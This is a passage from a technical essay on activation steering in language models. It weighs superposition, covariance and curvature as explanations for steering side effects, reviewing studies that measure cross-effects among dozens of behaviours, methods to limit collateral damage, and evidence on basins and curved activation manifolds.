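Suppose steering raises the target behaviour by one point on some scale, and the model's output responds equally to movement along each behaviour's direction. A typical side effect would then be 0.016 points with D = 4,096 and 0.14 points with D = 48, the participation ratio of the earlier cloud whose variances fall as 1/n. The largest side effect among 66 other behaviours would be about 0.04 and 0.36 points, respectively. Increases and decreases would be equally common, and the effects would follow no common pattern. Steering behaviour A would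 change B as much as steering B changes A, because the cosine between their directions is the same in either order.

### More features than dimensions

The superposition hypothesis holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is any property of the input that the model represents, such as being written in French. If the hypothesis is right, some overlap between features is unavoidable. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed this in small networks that had to compress a list of features and then recover them. When the features were common, a network with two dimensions represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When the features were rarer, it represented four, arranged as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

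The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example, with two features in one dimension. The activation is h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. A later layer can treat a positive h as feature 1 and a negative h as feature 2. It makes a mistake only when both features are present, because they cancel out. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs.

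The same overlap, which almost never causes errors in normal use, can cause side effects in steering. Adding 1 to h produces feature 1 in inputs that had neither feature, but it erases feature 2 from nearly every input that contained it.

Overlaps in a large model should be far smaller than this, but there could be many of them. If 100,000 features point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a push of length one along one feature changes each of the others by only about 0.016, yet the squares of these changes add up to about 24. Choosing the directions more carefully would hardly help, because according to a lower bound that Shi and colleagues review, at least one pair among that many features must have an overlap of 0.015 or more. Later layers may filter out changes below some threshold, in which case a weak push would have few side effects and a strong push many.

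However, features may not point in random directions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because they are related in the data. Its example places rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails in three dimensions. If rock, paper and scissors lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and heads and tails are opposites on a line perpendicular to it, a push of length one towards rock lowers paper and scissors by a half each and leaves heads and tails unchanged. The average squared cosine between pairs of the five features is 0.18, lower than the 0.33 expected for random directions, but the side effects all fall on related features.

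### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, from August 2026, makes it possible to test the geometric predictions. The team measured 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours ranged from empathy and humour to strictness in refusing requests and the habit of adding security checks to code. For each model, the team built a table called the cross-effect matrix:

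1. For each behaviour, they built a difference-in-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and scaled it to length one.
2. They added this vector at a middle layer at five strengths, from suppressing the behaviour to inducing it, within the widest range at which the text stayed coherent.
3. At each strength, the model answered 96 prompts four times. The prompts included coding problems, angry complaints and borderline requests, so that every behaviour had a chance to appear.
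4. A separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, judged every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt and behaviour, the team fitted a straight line to the score against steering strength. They averaged the slopes over prompts and multiplied by the width of the strength range.

Each entry in the table is therefore the total change in one behaviour as the operator moves another from strongest suppression to strongest inducement. Someone who starts from the unsteered model would see about half that change. The full table took about 128,000 answers per model. The team counted a steering vector as valid only if it reliably changed the behaviour it targeted, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors in the three models.

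After correction for the number of comparisons, 33% of the pairs in Gemma-3-4B and about 50% in the other two models showed significant side effects. On average, each vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was a 1.09-point increase in volunteering suggestions when the model was steered towards clear explanations of policy. The design could not detect effects much below 0.1 points, so the median over all pairs would be lower.

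Steering along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This change was about thirty times smaller than the median significant side effect. The result is strong evidence against chance overlap as the main cause of side effects, because a random direction should overlap with the other behaviours' directions about as much as an unrelated steering vector does, and so should cause similar side effects. The control covered only six cells and one random seed, but sampling error seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

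### One pattern behind many side effects

The side effects also had a common pattern, running from terse answers to elaborate ones. In each model, this pattern alone explained about 64% of the variance in the table. Vectors at the elaborate end increase initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and reduce punchiness and minimal answers.

The low participation ratios of these tables are consistent with this. If one pattern accounts for 64% of the variance, the ratio can be at most 1/0.64², or about 2.4. The measured ratio was about 2.3 before the team put the behaviours on a common scale.

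This pattern doesn't account for every side effect. When the team subtracted it, they found that 43% to 50% of the significant effects came mostly from something else, and at least 80% kept their sign. An operator who knew only how much a vector lengthens the model's answers would still miss many of its side effects.

The choice of behaviours may partly explain the pattern. Many of the 67 involve saying more, such as giving examples, setting exercises, expanding a story or documenting code. A list of mostly factual beliefs might have produced a different leading pattern. The behaviours' scores on unsteered text had no such dominant pattern, though, so they are not simply duplicates of one another.

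The judge could also have created the pattern by scoring longer answers higher on many behaviours. To test this, the team estimated how each score rises with length in unsteered text and removed that contribution. The leading pattern then explained 71% to 76% of the variance, more than before, so this length bias doesn't account for it. But vectors that lengthened answers more did follow the pattern more strongly (rank correlation about 0.93), which suggests that steering does change how much the model elaborates.

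It is less certain that the judge's scores match human opinion. A second language model agreed closely with the judge (rank correlation 0.93), but the two models could share a bias. One member of the team rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement with the judge reached the team's target for only four.

Another possible cause is the prompts used to build the vectors. If prompts that express a behaviour usually call for doing more than prompts that suppress it, every vector will contain the same "do more" component. Averaging over more prompt pairs would not remove this confound.

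### Why the angle between two vectors is a poor guide

Researchers often check for side effects by measuring the cosine between two steering vectors. This check can miss side effects because the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction that determines how much of it appears in the output. Suppose a model's thoroughness depends on movement along (1, −1), and its tendency to disclose uncertainty depends on movement along (1, 1). The steering vector for thoroughness, (1, 0), raises both behaviours by one. The vector for disclosure, (0, 1), raises disclosure by one and lowers thoroughness by one. Each side effect is as large as the intended effect, although the cosine between the vectors is zero.

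The signs in this example match a result from Gemma-3-4B, where steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure reduced thoroughness. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. A symmetric measure gives the same value in both directions, so it cannot correctly predict both effects in such a pair.

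On held-out behaviours, the cosine explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in side effects in the three models. The best of several adjusted versions explained 23%, but different versions worked best in different models, and an operator would have to measure the side effects to know which to choose. The cosine with the refusal vector did not correlate positively with the measured change in refusal, so a steering vector perpendicular to the refusal vector may still affect refusal.

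This is a serious problem for premise 3 in its simple geometric form, where dimensionality matters only because it sets the typical size of the cosines. If the actual cosines explain so little, their typical size can't explain the differences between pairs of behaviours. Typical size might still help explain why one model has more side effects than another, but three models are too few to test that.

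### Forecasting from unsteered text

The same team developed a forecast that represents the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It needs a steering vector v for the first, but only ordinary text for the second:

1. Collect between about 1,300 and 2,000 answers from the unsteered model, with the judge's scores and the activations at the steered layer and at a layer four or five further on.
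2. For each behaviour, fit a linear probe r that predicts its score from the later activation.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
4. Calculate r·(Wv). The matrix estimates what the push will have become by the later layer, and the probe estimates how much that will change the behaviour.

The team tested the method on behaviours whose side effects had not been given to it. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects, as a range over the three models. The tests used only the 37 to 46 affected behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably in ordinary text.

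| Method | New steered behaviour | New affected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.14 to 0.28 | 0.14 to 0.23 |
| Cosine after whitening | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.21 to 0.32 |
| Probe without W | 0.25 to 0.34 | 0.22 to 0.29 |
| Propagation forecast | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.27 to 0.37 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.47 to 0.52 | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.79 to 0.89 |

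The forecast beat the plain cosine in all six tests, but it is far from the best possible. Its correlation for new steered behaviours fell to between 0.22 and 0.30 when all 67 affected behaviours were included. Copying the side effects of a similar behaviour worked better than the forecast, but it requires a large table of side effects that have already been measured.

Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast gave the correct sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The plain cosine was right 66% to 75% of the time on the tenth it ranked largest, and the two methods were not statistically distinguishable. The forecast's advantage over the cosine is therefore more in ranking side effects, and in covering behaviours that have no working steering vector, than in predicting the signs of the largest effects.

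The forecast also found fewer of the largest side effects than a simple list of the behaviours that respond to almost any steering. The affected behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of side effects, while the steered behaviour alone explained 5% to 15%. An operator should probably check the behaviours that usually change first.

Most of the error seems to come from the probes. When the team ran the steering and gave the probes the real change in activation instead of Wv, the correlation for new steered behaviours was still only 0.33 to 0.45. Refitting the probes to measured side effects raised it to between 0.65 and 0.70. The later activations therefore contain much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract, perhaps because steering produces activations unlike those in ordinary text.

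The covariance spectrum affects this forecast through W. The team fitted W by ridge regression, which multiplies the estimate along a direction of variance λ by λ/(λ + ρ), where ρ is a penalty. The best forecasts came from penalties large enough to leave roughly a few dozen directions in use. But keeping only the 33 to 100 directions with the most variance and leaving out W gave worse forecasts in all six tests, so how the model transforms a push between layers matters as well as how much its activations vary.

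### Using the covariance to limit damage

Steering can also reduce ordinary abilities. Shi and colleagues point out that in the *AXBENCH* comparison, stronger steering made models follow instructions less well with every method. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to limit such losses with a method called COAST. They define the damage from moving an activation from h to x as the average squared change along the directions f of all other features:

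damage = average of (f·(x − h))² = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

Here Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody can list all of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues instead use the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text, which equals the covariance matrix if the activations average to zero. A push then counts as more damaging in directions where activations are usually large.

COAST keeps the length of the activation fixed and sets its cosine with the target direction to a chosen value. Many points satisfy both conditions, and COAST searches for the one that does the least damage. If Σ were the same in every direction, COAST would rotate the activation straight towards the target, as the method called Slerp does.

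In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the correlation between predicted damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six short tests of knowledge and reasoning. But the data points came from different steering strengths, and a stronger push raises the damage score and usually lowers accuracy too. The length of the push alone might have predicted accuracy just as well.

Comparing COAST with Slerp shows more clearly what the covariance adds. Across four models, the accuracy gap, averaged over steering strengths, ranged from 0.25 percentage points in Slerp's favour to 0.33 in COAST's. COAST did better on school maths problems in all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but that test has only 100 questions. At the same steering success, COAST was up to 20 points more accurate than plain vector addition. Since Slerp preserved accuracy about as well as COAST, most of that gain probably comes from keeping the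 activation's length fixed. COAST slowed generation by 0.9% to 4%.

A small gain from using the covariance is unsurprising if a direction's variance is a poor guide to its effect on the output. In the earlier two-dimensional example, direction 1 had a variance of 100 but little effect, and direction 2 had a variance of 1 and a large effect. If we minimised COAST's measure of damage for a given increase in the target score, without its constraint on length, almost the whole push would go along direction 2. The resulting divergence is about 0.049, roughly four times that of an equal push along both directions and a thousand times that of the best push. The method may do better in real models, since Cai and colleagues found signs that moving along high-variance directions can destabilise training.

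### Removing what other concepts share

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use covariance to clean the steering vector itself. They start with the average activation for the target concept minus the average over all concepts. They then look for directions along which the target's activations spread far from the overall average while those of other concepts stay close to it. These are the leading eigenvectors of

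S_target − r·S_others

where each S measures spread around the overall average, S_others is the mean over the other concepts, and r sets how heavily to penalise what they share. The method keeps the part of the vector that lies in a small number of these directions, such as 32, and discards the rest.

To test the filter, the team introduced a confound by choosing training examples for ten concepts so that about 90% came from a single topic. Without the filter, the steering vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and its score fell by 46% compared with a balanced set. With the filter, the cosine was 0.07 and the score fell by 12%, although the method had no information about topics.

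The filter also helped without a planted confound. On *AXBENCH*, which scores concept presence, fluency and instruction following together from 0 to 2, it beat the strongest other steering method by 0.28 to 0.32 points in three models, though prompting still scored higher. In a separate test, 23 human raters gave the filtered vectors 1.01 and the next best method no more than 0.66. The team tuned the settings for each concept, but with one fixed setting the method still beat every other steering method in 10 of 12 comparisons across models and tasks.

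These scores measure how fluent and relevant the answers are, but they don't cover a wide range of other behaviours. A cross-effect matrix built with filtered vectors would show whether the shared pattern of elaboration comes from the contrast prompts. If it does, the pattern should shrink when the filter removes what the vectors have in common.

### Side effects of single features

Overlap may be more useful as a local measure. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with individual sparse-autoencoder features, 300 per model. Duan measured stability, which is high when a push changes the token scores similarly across contexts. Duan also measured collateral spread by counting how many features in a later layer changed noticeably, usually relative to the size of the change in token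 scores.

One of the predictors was crowding, the average overlap between a feature's direction and those of its nearest neighbours. Unlike a layer's dimensionality, crowding differs from one feature to the next. In GPT-2-small, it had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the raw count of changed features, which is consistent with the overlap argument. In Pythia-70M, however, geometric measures barely predicted the count. The best single predictor in both Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B was how strongly the feature's direction directly affects the token scores, which is closer to output sensitivity than to crowding.

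Duan then used combinations of predictors to choose features predicted to steer cleanly and tested them on new text. In GPT-2-small, the chosen features had 13% less collateral spread for the same effect than the features predicted to steer least cleanly, and they were more stable. In Llama-3.1-8B, collateral spread was 26% lower, but stability was no better. Pythia-70M showed a clear gain only in stability, and Gemma-2-2B showed only a small reduction in collateral spread.

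The results also depended on the autoencoder. When Duan replaced Llama-3.1-8B's autoencoder of about 32,000 features with one of about 128,000, the predictors were still informative, but using them to choose features no longer reliably reduced collateral spread. The model was the same, so the measured side effects depend partly on how the autoencoder divides the activations into features.

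## Curvature: how far a straight push can go

The small-push formula describes only what happens close to the original activation, but steering often moves it much further. If natural activations lie on a curved surface, a long straight push will move the activation off that surface, and the later layers will process a kind of activation that ordinary text never produces.

### Seven days on a circle

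Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week roughly as a circle. When it answers questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, its activations for the seven possible answers form a loop in calendar order. Suppose this loop is a perfect circle of radius 1 with the days evenly spaced. Neighbouring days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart, so Monday and Thursday are 154.3 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them lies at a distance from the centre of

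cos(154.3°/2) ≈ 0.22

A route around the circle would stay at a distance of 1 and pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

| Days apart | Distance of the line's midpoint from the centre | Length of the arc divided by length of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1.38 |

Activations near the centre barely distinguish one day from another. Suppose the model scores each day by the activation's component in that day's direction. At Tuesday's position, the scores range from 1 for Tuesday to −0.90 for Friday and Saturday. Halfway along the line from Monday to Thursday, they range only from 0.20 to −0.22. Because no day scores highly there, a token that isn't a day may become the most likely.

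No single steering vector can move every day of the week forward by three days. The step from Monday to Thursday points in a different direction from the step from Tuesday to Friday. The seven possible steps add up to zero, so a difference-in-means vector built from all seven would be zero.

Short pushes do much less harm than long ones. If an activation on a circle of radius r moves a distance s along the tangent, it ends up √(r² + s²) − r away from the circle, which is about s²/(2r) when s is small. A push of 0.1r moves it 0.005r away from the circle, but a push of r moves it 0.41r away. An operator can't work out the limit from dimensionality, because circles of every radius have the same intrinsic and embedding dimensions.

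### Patterns that monkeys could not learn to produce

Neuroscientists have tested how easily a population of neurons can leave its usual range of activity. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) recorded 85 to 91 neural units in the motor cortex of two monkeys that learned to move a cursor on a screen by changing their neural activity. A computer first reduced the activity to ten dimensions that captured how the units varied together, then converted those ten numbers into a cursor velocity.

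Once a monkey could control the cursor, the team changed the conversion. In 42 sessions, they changed only the second step, so the monkey could succeed with patterns inside its usual ten-dimensional subspace. In 54 others, they changed the first step, so the monkey needed patterns outside it. Both kinds of change disrupted control equally at first. The monkeys then regained good control when the patterns they needed were inside the subspace, but improved little when they were outside. Both kinds of change also required similar changes from individual units, so neither this nor the initial disruption explains the difference.

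Sadtler and colleagues call this subspace an "intrinsic manifold", but it is flat, and its embedding dimension is ten. Their experiment is therefore about leaving a flat subspace, which a straight push can do without any curvature. The experiment also covers only a few hours of learning, and they suggest that practice over several days might change the subspace itself.

The order of the patterns matters too. In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, Oby and colleagues (2025) used a similar interface to challenge monkeys to run a natural sequence of motor cortex activity backwards. The monkeys couldn't, even with visual feedback and rewards, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where part of the team works. In a commentary on the study, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) describes these sequences as unable to change rapidly, which leaves open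 whether long training could alter them.

In both experiments, the monkeys had to generate the patterns themselves, whereas a steering vector imposes a pattern whether or not any text could have led the model to produce it. The low-variance vectors trained by Cai and colleagues suggest that an imposed pattern can be useful even if the network rarely or never produces it on its own.

Direct stimulation of neurons is a closer parallel to steering. In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2025) perturbed the motor cortex during reaching movements. They found that a self-contained, low-dimensional system shapes the activity there, according to a talk abstract from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre. Stimulation changed behaviour only to the extent that it changed activity within that system's subspace. Circuits can also undo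 a disturbance. In mice, the activity that prepares a movement returns quickly after experimenters silence the premotor cortex on one side of the brain, but not after they silence both sides.

These results suggest that the effect of a push depends on what the network does next as well as where the push lands. *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations*, a 2026 commentary, proposes classifying perturbations by whether they follow the paths that activity normally takes. It predicts that spikes induced by an experimenter usually don't follow them.

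### Steering along the curve

The weekday circle comes from a May 2026 experiment in which Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight and curved routes. They averaged Llama's layer 28 activations over questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities for the same questions. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99. Straight-line distances between the activations had a lower correlation with distances along the output curve, at 0.89. The gap was much larger for questions about people's ages, where the correlation was 0.999 for distances along the curves and 0.36 for straight-line distances.

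They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a route from one day to another. On the curved route, probability moved smoothly from each day to the next. On the straight route, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* adds that some tokens predicted along the straight route weren't days of the week. Over the whole route, the outputs strayed from the natural output curve by a total of 0.34 on the curved route and 0.93 on the straight one. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, straight routes strayed 2.8 times as far as curved ones on average.

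However, both routes start and end at the same activations. A straight push of the right length from Monday's average would reach Thursday's, so the straight route is worse only at the strengths in between. The experiment also moves between fixed averages, whereas ordinary steering adds one vector to activations that vary by prompt. The factor of 2.8 is therefore not an estimate of how much an operator could reduce the side effects of an honesty vector.

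Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The routes they found followed the activation curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This agreement is partly a result of restricting the search to 32 directions of large variance. Other routes to the same outputs could exist outside those directions.

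A further test used a two-dimensional surface. The team assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a random walk over the grid, written as a sequence of words. After enough text, the model predicted words from neighbouring squares. Steering along the fitted surface moved the predicted position along one axis and barely changed it along the other, while straight steering made it jump between the endpoints.

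*The Shape of Beliefs* had already found a side effect of ignoring curvature. Llama 3.2 1B was given a long list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and its prediction for the next number showed its estimates of their mean and spread. A straight push towards a higher estimated mean also widened the estimated spread. A push along the curve of average activations changed the mean and, over part of the range, left the spread almost unchanged. This fits the weekday example, where the scores even out towards the centre of the circle.

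An independent reproduction confirmed the steering result but not every supporting measurement. The original work trained linear probes to read the mean from the activations and reported how well the probe for one value could be predicted from the probes for nearby values. The reproduction got substantially lower similarity scores for these predictions, even with the original code. The original work also reported that the dimensionality of this set of probes fell at the last layer. That drop disappeared when the probes were retrained with a different optimisation algorithm, so it was at least partly a result of the fitting method.

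### Traits with no obvious curve

Days, ages and means have a natural order, so researchers know which averages to connect, but honesty and refusal have no such ordered set of values. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to find the curve automatically. Their method maps each activation to a new space whose coordinates include products of the original ones. A straight push in that space corresponds to a curved path among the original activations. The method applies the push there, converts the result back approximately, and restores whatever part of the original activation the mapping left out.

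On artificial data spread over parts of a sphere, the curved method did about as well as ordinary steering when curvature was low and much better when it was high. The results for language models were mixed. Across eight traits in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, the curved method had the larger effect in ten of 16 comparisons, ordinary steering did in five, and the two tied in one.

| Trait and model | Straight | Curved |
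|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking, Llama (change in probability) | 16% | 47% |
| Accepting correction, Llama (change in probability) | 21% | 17% |
| Accepting correction, Phi (change in probability) | 2.1% | 93.4% |
| Rudeness, Llama (change in score out of 100) | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Rudeness, Phi (change in score out of 100) | 61 | 100 |

The straight method won by 60 points on rudeness in Llama, which shouldn't happen if curvature were the main obstacle. Raval and colleagues suggest that some traits are more curved than others. To illustrate why following a curve works, they divided Llama's activations for accepting correction into clusters and found that each cluster had its own best steering direction. But this is the only multiple-choice trait on which the straight method did better in Llama. These scores also measure only the target trait, so they don't show whether following a curve reduces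 side effects.

The team's evidence that activation space is curved also has a weakness. They trained small networks to compress activations into a few coordinates and reconstruct them. They then divided the length of the shortest route between two points along the learned surface by the length of the straight line between them, and took a ratio far from 1 as a sign of curvature. But their formula measures the route in the units of the activations and the line in the units of the compressed coordinates, so a flat surface would have a ratio of 3 if reconstruction tripled every distance.

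### Capability loss at high strength

Leaving the surface might also explain why strong steering damages a model's general abilities. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a formula. For each prompt, the paper takes one answer that shows the trait and one that doesn't, and defines preference as the log of the ratio between their probabilities. Utility depends on the sum of those probabilities, so it falls when the model becomes more likely to give some other response.

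They assume that the later layers handle an activation less reliably the further it is from the surface. For a push of strength m, this reliability is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^−p

where m₀ is the strength at which the push meets the surface. L is large when the push runs nearly parallel to the surface and small when it cuts across. Utility depends on strength only through D(m), while preference depends on (αm + β)·D(m), where α measures how well the push is aligned with the trait.

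Suppose m₀ and β are 0, α is 1, L is 4 and p is 0.5. At a strength of 4, reliability is 0.45 and the preference term is 1.79. Doubling the strength to 8 cuts reliability to 0.24 and raises the preference term only to 1.94. So beyond some point, a stronger push greatly reduces utility and has very little extra effect on the trait.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the fitted curves explained over 95% of the variation in most settings. This is only indirect evidence for the surface, because Xu and colleagues never measured a surface or any activation's distance from it. The utility curve has up to eight adjustable constants, so it could fit many single-peaked shapes, whatever their cause. Utility also falls if the model gives a good answer in different words.

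Their other experiments suggest that a push can work much better and still be straight. They trained a steering vector to raise preference while keeping both reference answers likely. On *AXBENCH* concepts in Gemma, it scored 1.65 out of 2, compared with 1.06 for a difference in means. Each method adds one fixed vector to every activation, so curvature can't account for the gap.

Adjusting the strength for each input can also help. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, used the largest straight push that kept an activation within the usual range for examples of the target behaviour. They reduced those examples to a few principal directions and used their covariance to measure the range. In five of six models, their method had the best average steering score among the methods tested. However, a covariance can't detect a hole in the middle of the examples. If the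 target examples were spread around a circle, the empty centre would count as the most typical point.

### Later layers that correct a push

According to all of these accounts, problems should arise once an activation leaves the surface, yet models often stay coherent under quite strong steering. In October 2026, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues proposed in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that later layers pull a displaced activation back towards the kinds that natural text produces. They studied four models of about 8 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families.

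Their main tool is a circular probe. It starts with an activation x and rotates it towards another direction u:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

x̂ and u are perpendicular unit vectors, so every point on the circle has the same length as x. The team ran the whole circle through one or more layers and measured how fast the output moved as θ changed. The layers bring nearby activations closer together where the output moves slowly and spread them apart where it moves quickly. Natural activations lay in basins, which are slow regions with faster regions on either side.

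The team also compared natural activations with synthetic ones. The most realistic synthetic set came from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural activations, so the two sets had the same covariance spectrum, participation ratio and effective rank, apart from sampling error. Yet natural activations typically grew a little longer in each layer, while synthetic ones often shrank. At the best layer for each model, a natural activation grew more than a synthetic one 96.5% to 99.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. So even the full covariance matrix leaves out something that affects how the model processes activations.

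As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of natural ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. Pairs of natural activations also tended to have a fast region between them, while pairs of synthetic ones usually shared a single basin. For many of these tests, the team removed the surrounding text so that the feed-forward blocks did most of the computation, and the results may be less clear-cut in ordinary use.

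On this view, steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, many tokens had two basins along the refusal direction, one for refusing and one for complying. The team asked the model why the sky is blue and pushed only the activation for the first token of its reply into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations for the rest of the reply mostly stayed in that basin without further pushes. This is a single example, but it suggests that steering at every token may be unnecessary.

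A larger test used the difference between average activations for English and Chinese text in Llama 3.1 8B. For each English token, the adaptive method chose the strength that would put the activation at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese and how often it was text in another script. The rest were ambiguous tokens such as punctuation.

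| Steering strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: other script | Web text: Chinese | Web text: other script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full difference vector | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| One tuned strength | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Most of the improvement came from tuning a single strength. The adaptive method, which aims for the slowest point of a basin, added one percentage point of Chinese tokens on Wikipedia and three on web text, although it needed almost no tuning and the single strength had been tuned on Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, the adaptive method was still ten points below the best possible choice, so the slowest point is often not the ideal target. The test measured only the script of the next token, not whether the Chinese text made sense or kept the meaning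 of the English.

### When each account predicts failure

If nothing corrects a displaced activation, damage should grow steadily with its distance from the surface. Long pushes across a tightly curved region should fail first, and a weaker push should always be safer. Under the basin account, a push can also fail by being too weak, because the activation stays in its original basin and later layers cancel much of the effect. A push that is too strong carries the activation past the target basin. Between these strengths, a small increase could change the behaviour abruptly.

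The weekday experiment has features of both. The sudden jumps between days look like crossings from one basin to another, but the tokens that weren't days suggest that correction was incomplete. One reason may be that Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28 of 32, which left few layers to correct the activations, whereas the language vector acted at layer 16. Repeating the straight route at several depths would test this. If later layers correct the activations, there should be fewer non-day tokens when more layers remain, provided the model has already worked out the answer by the layer where it is pushed.

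The two accounts may also apply at different scales. Finlayson and colleagues expect that very similar activations, such as those for one token in slightly different contexts, may lie on a low-dimensional surface. English and Chinese might then occupy different basins, while the days of the week lie in order along a curve within one basin.

The smooth curves that Xu and colleagues fitted don't show whether each prompt's response rises gradually or in a step, because averaging over prompts that switch at different strengths would also produce a smooth curve. Plotting each prompt separately would distinguish the two. The same experiment could measure side effects, since crossing into another basin might change everything that differs between the two basins at once. A cross-effect matrix measured just below and just above the switching strength would show whether side effects build up gradually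 or appear together with the target behaviour.
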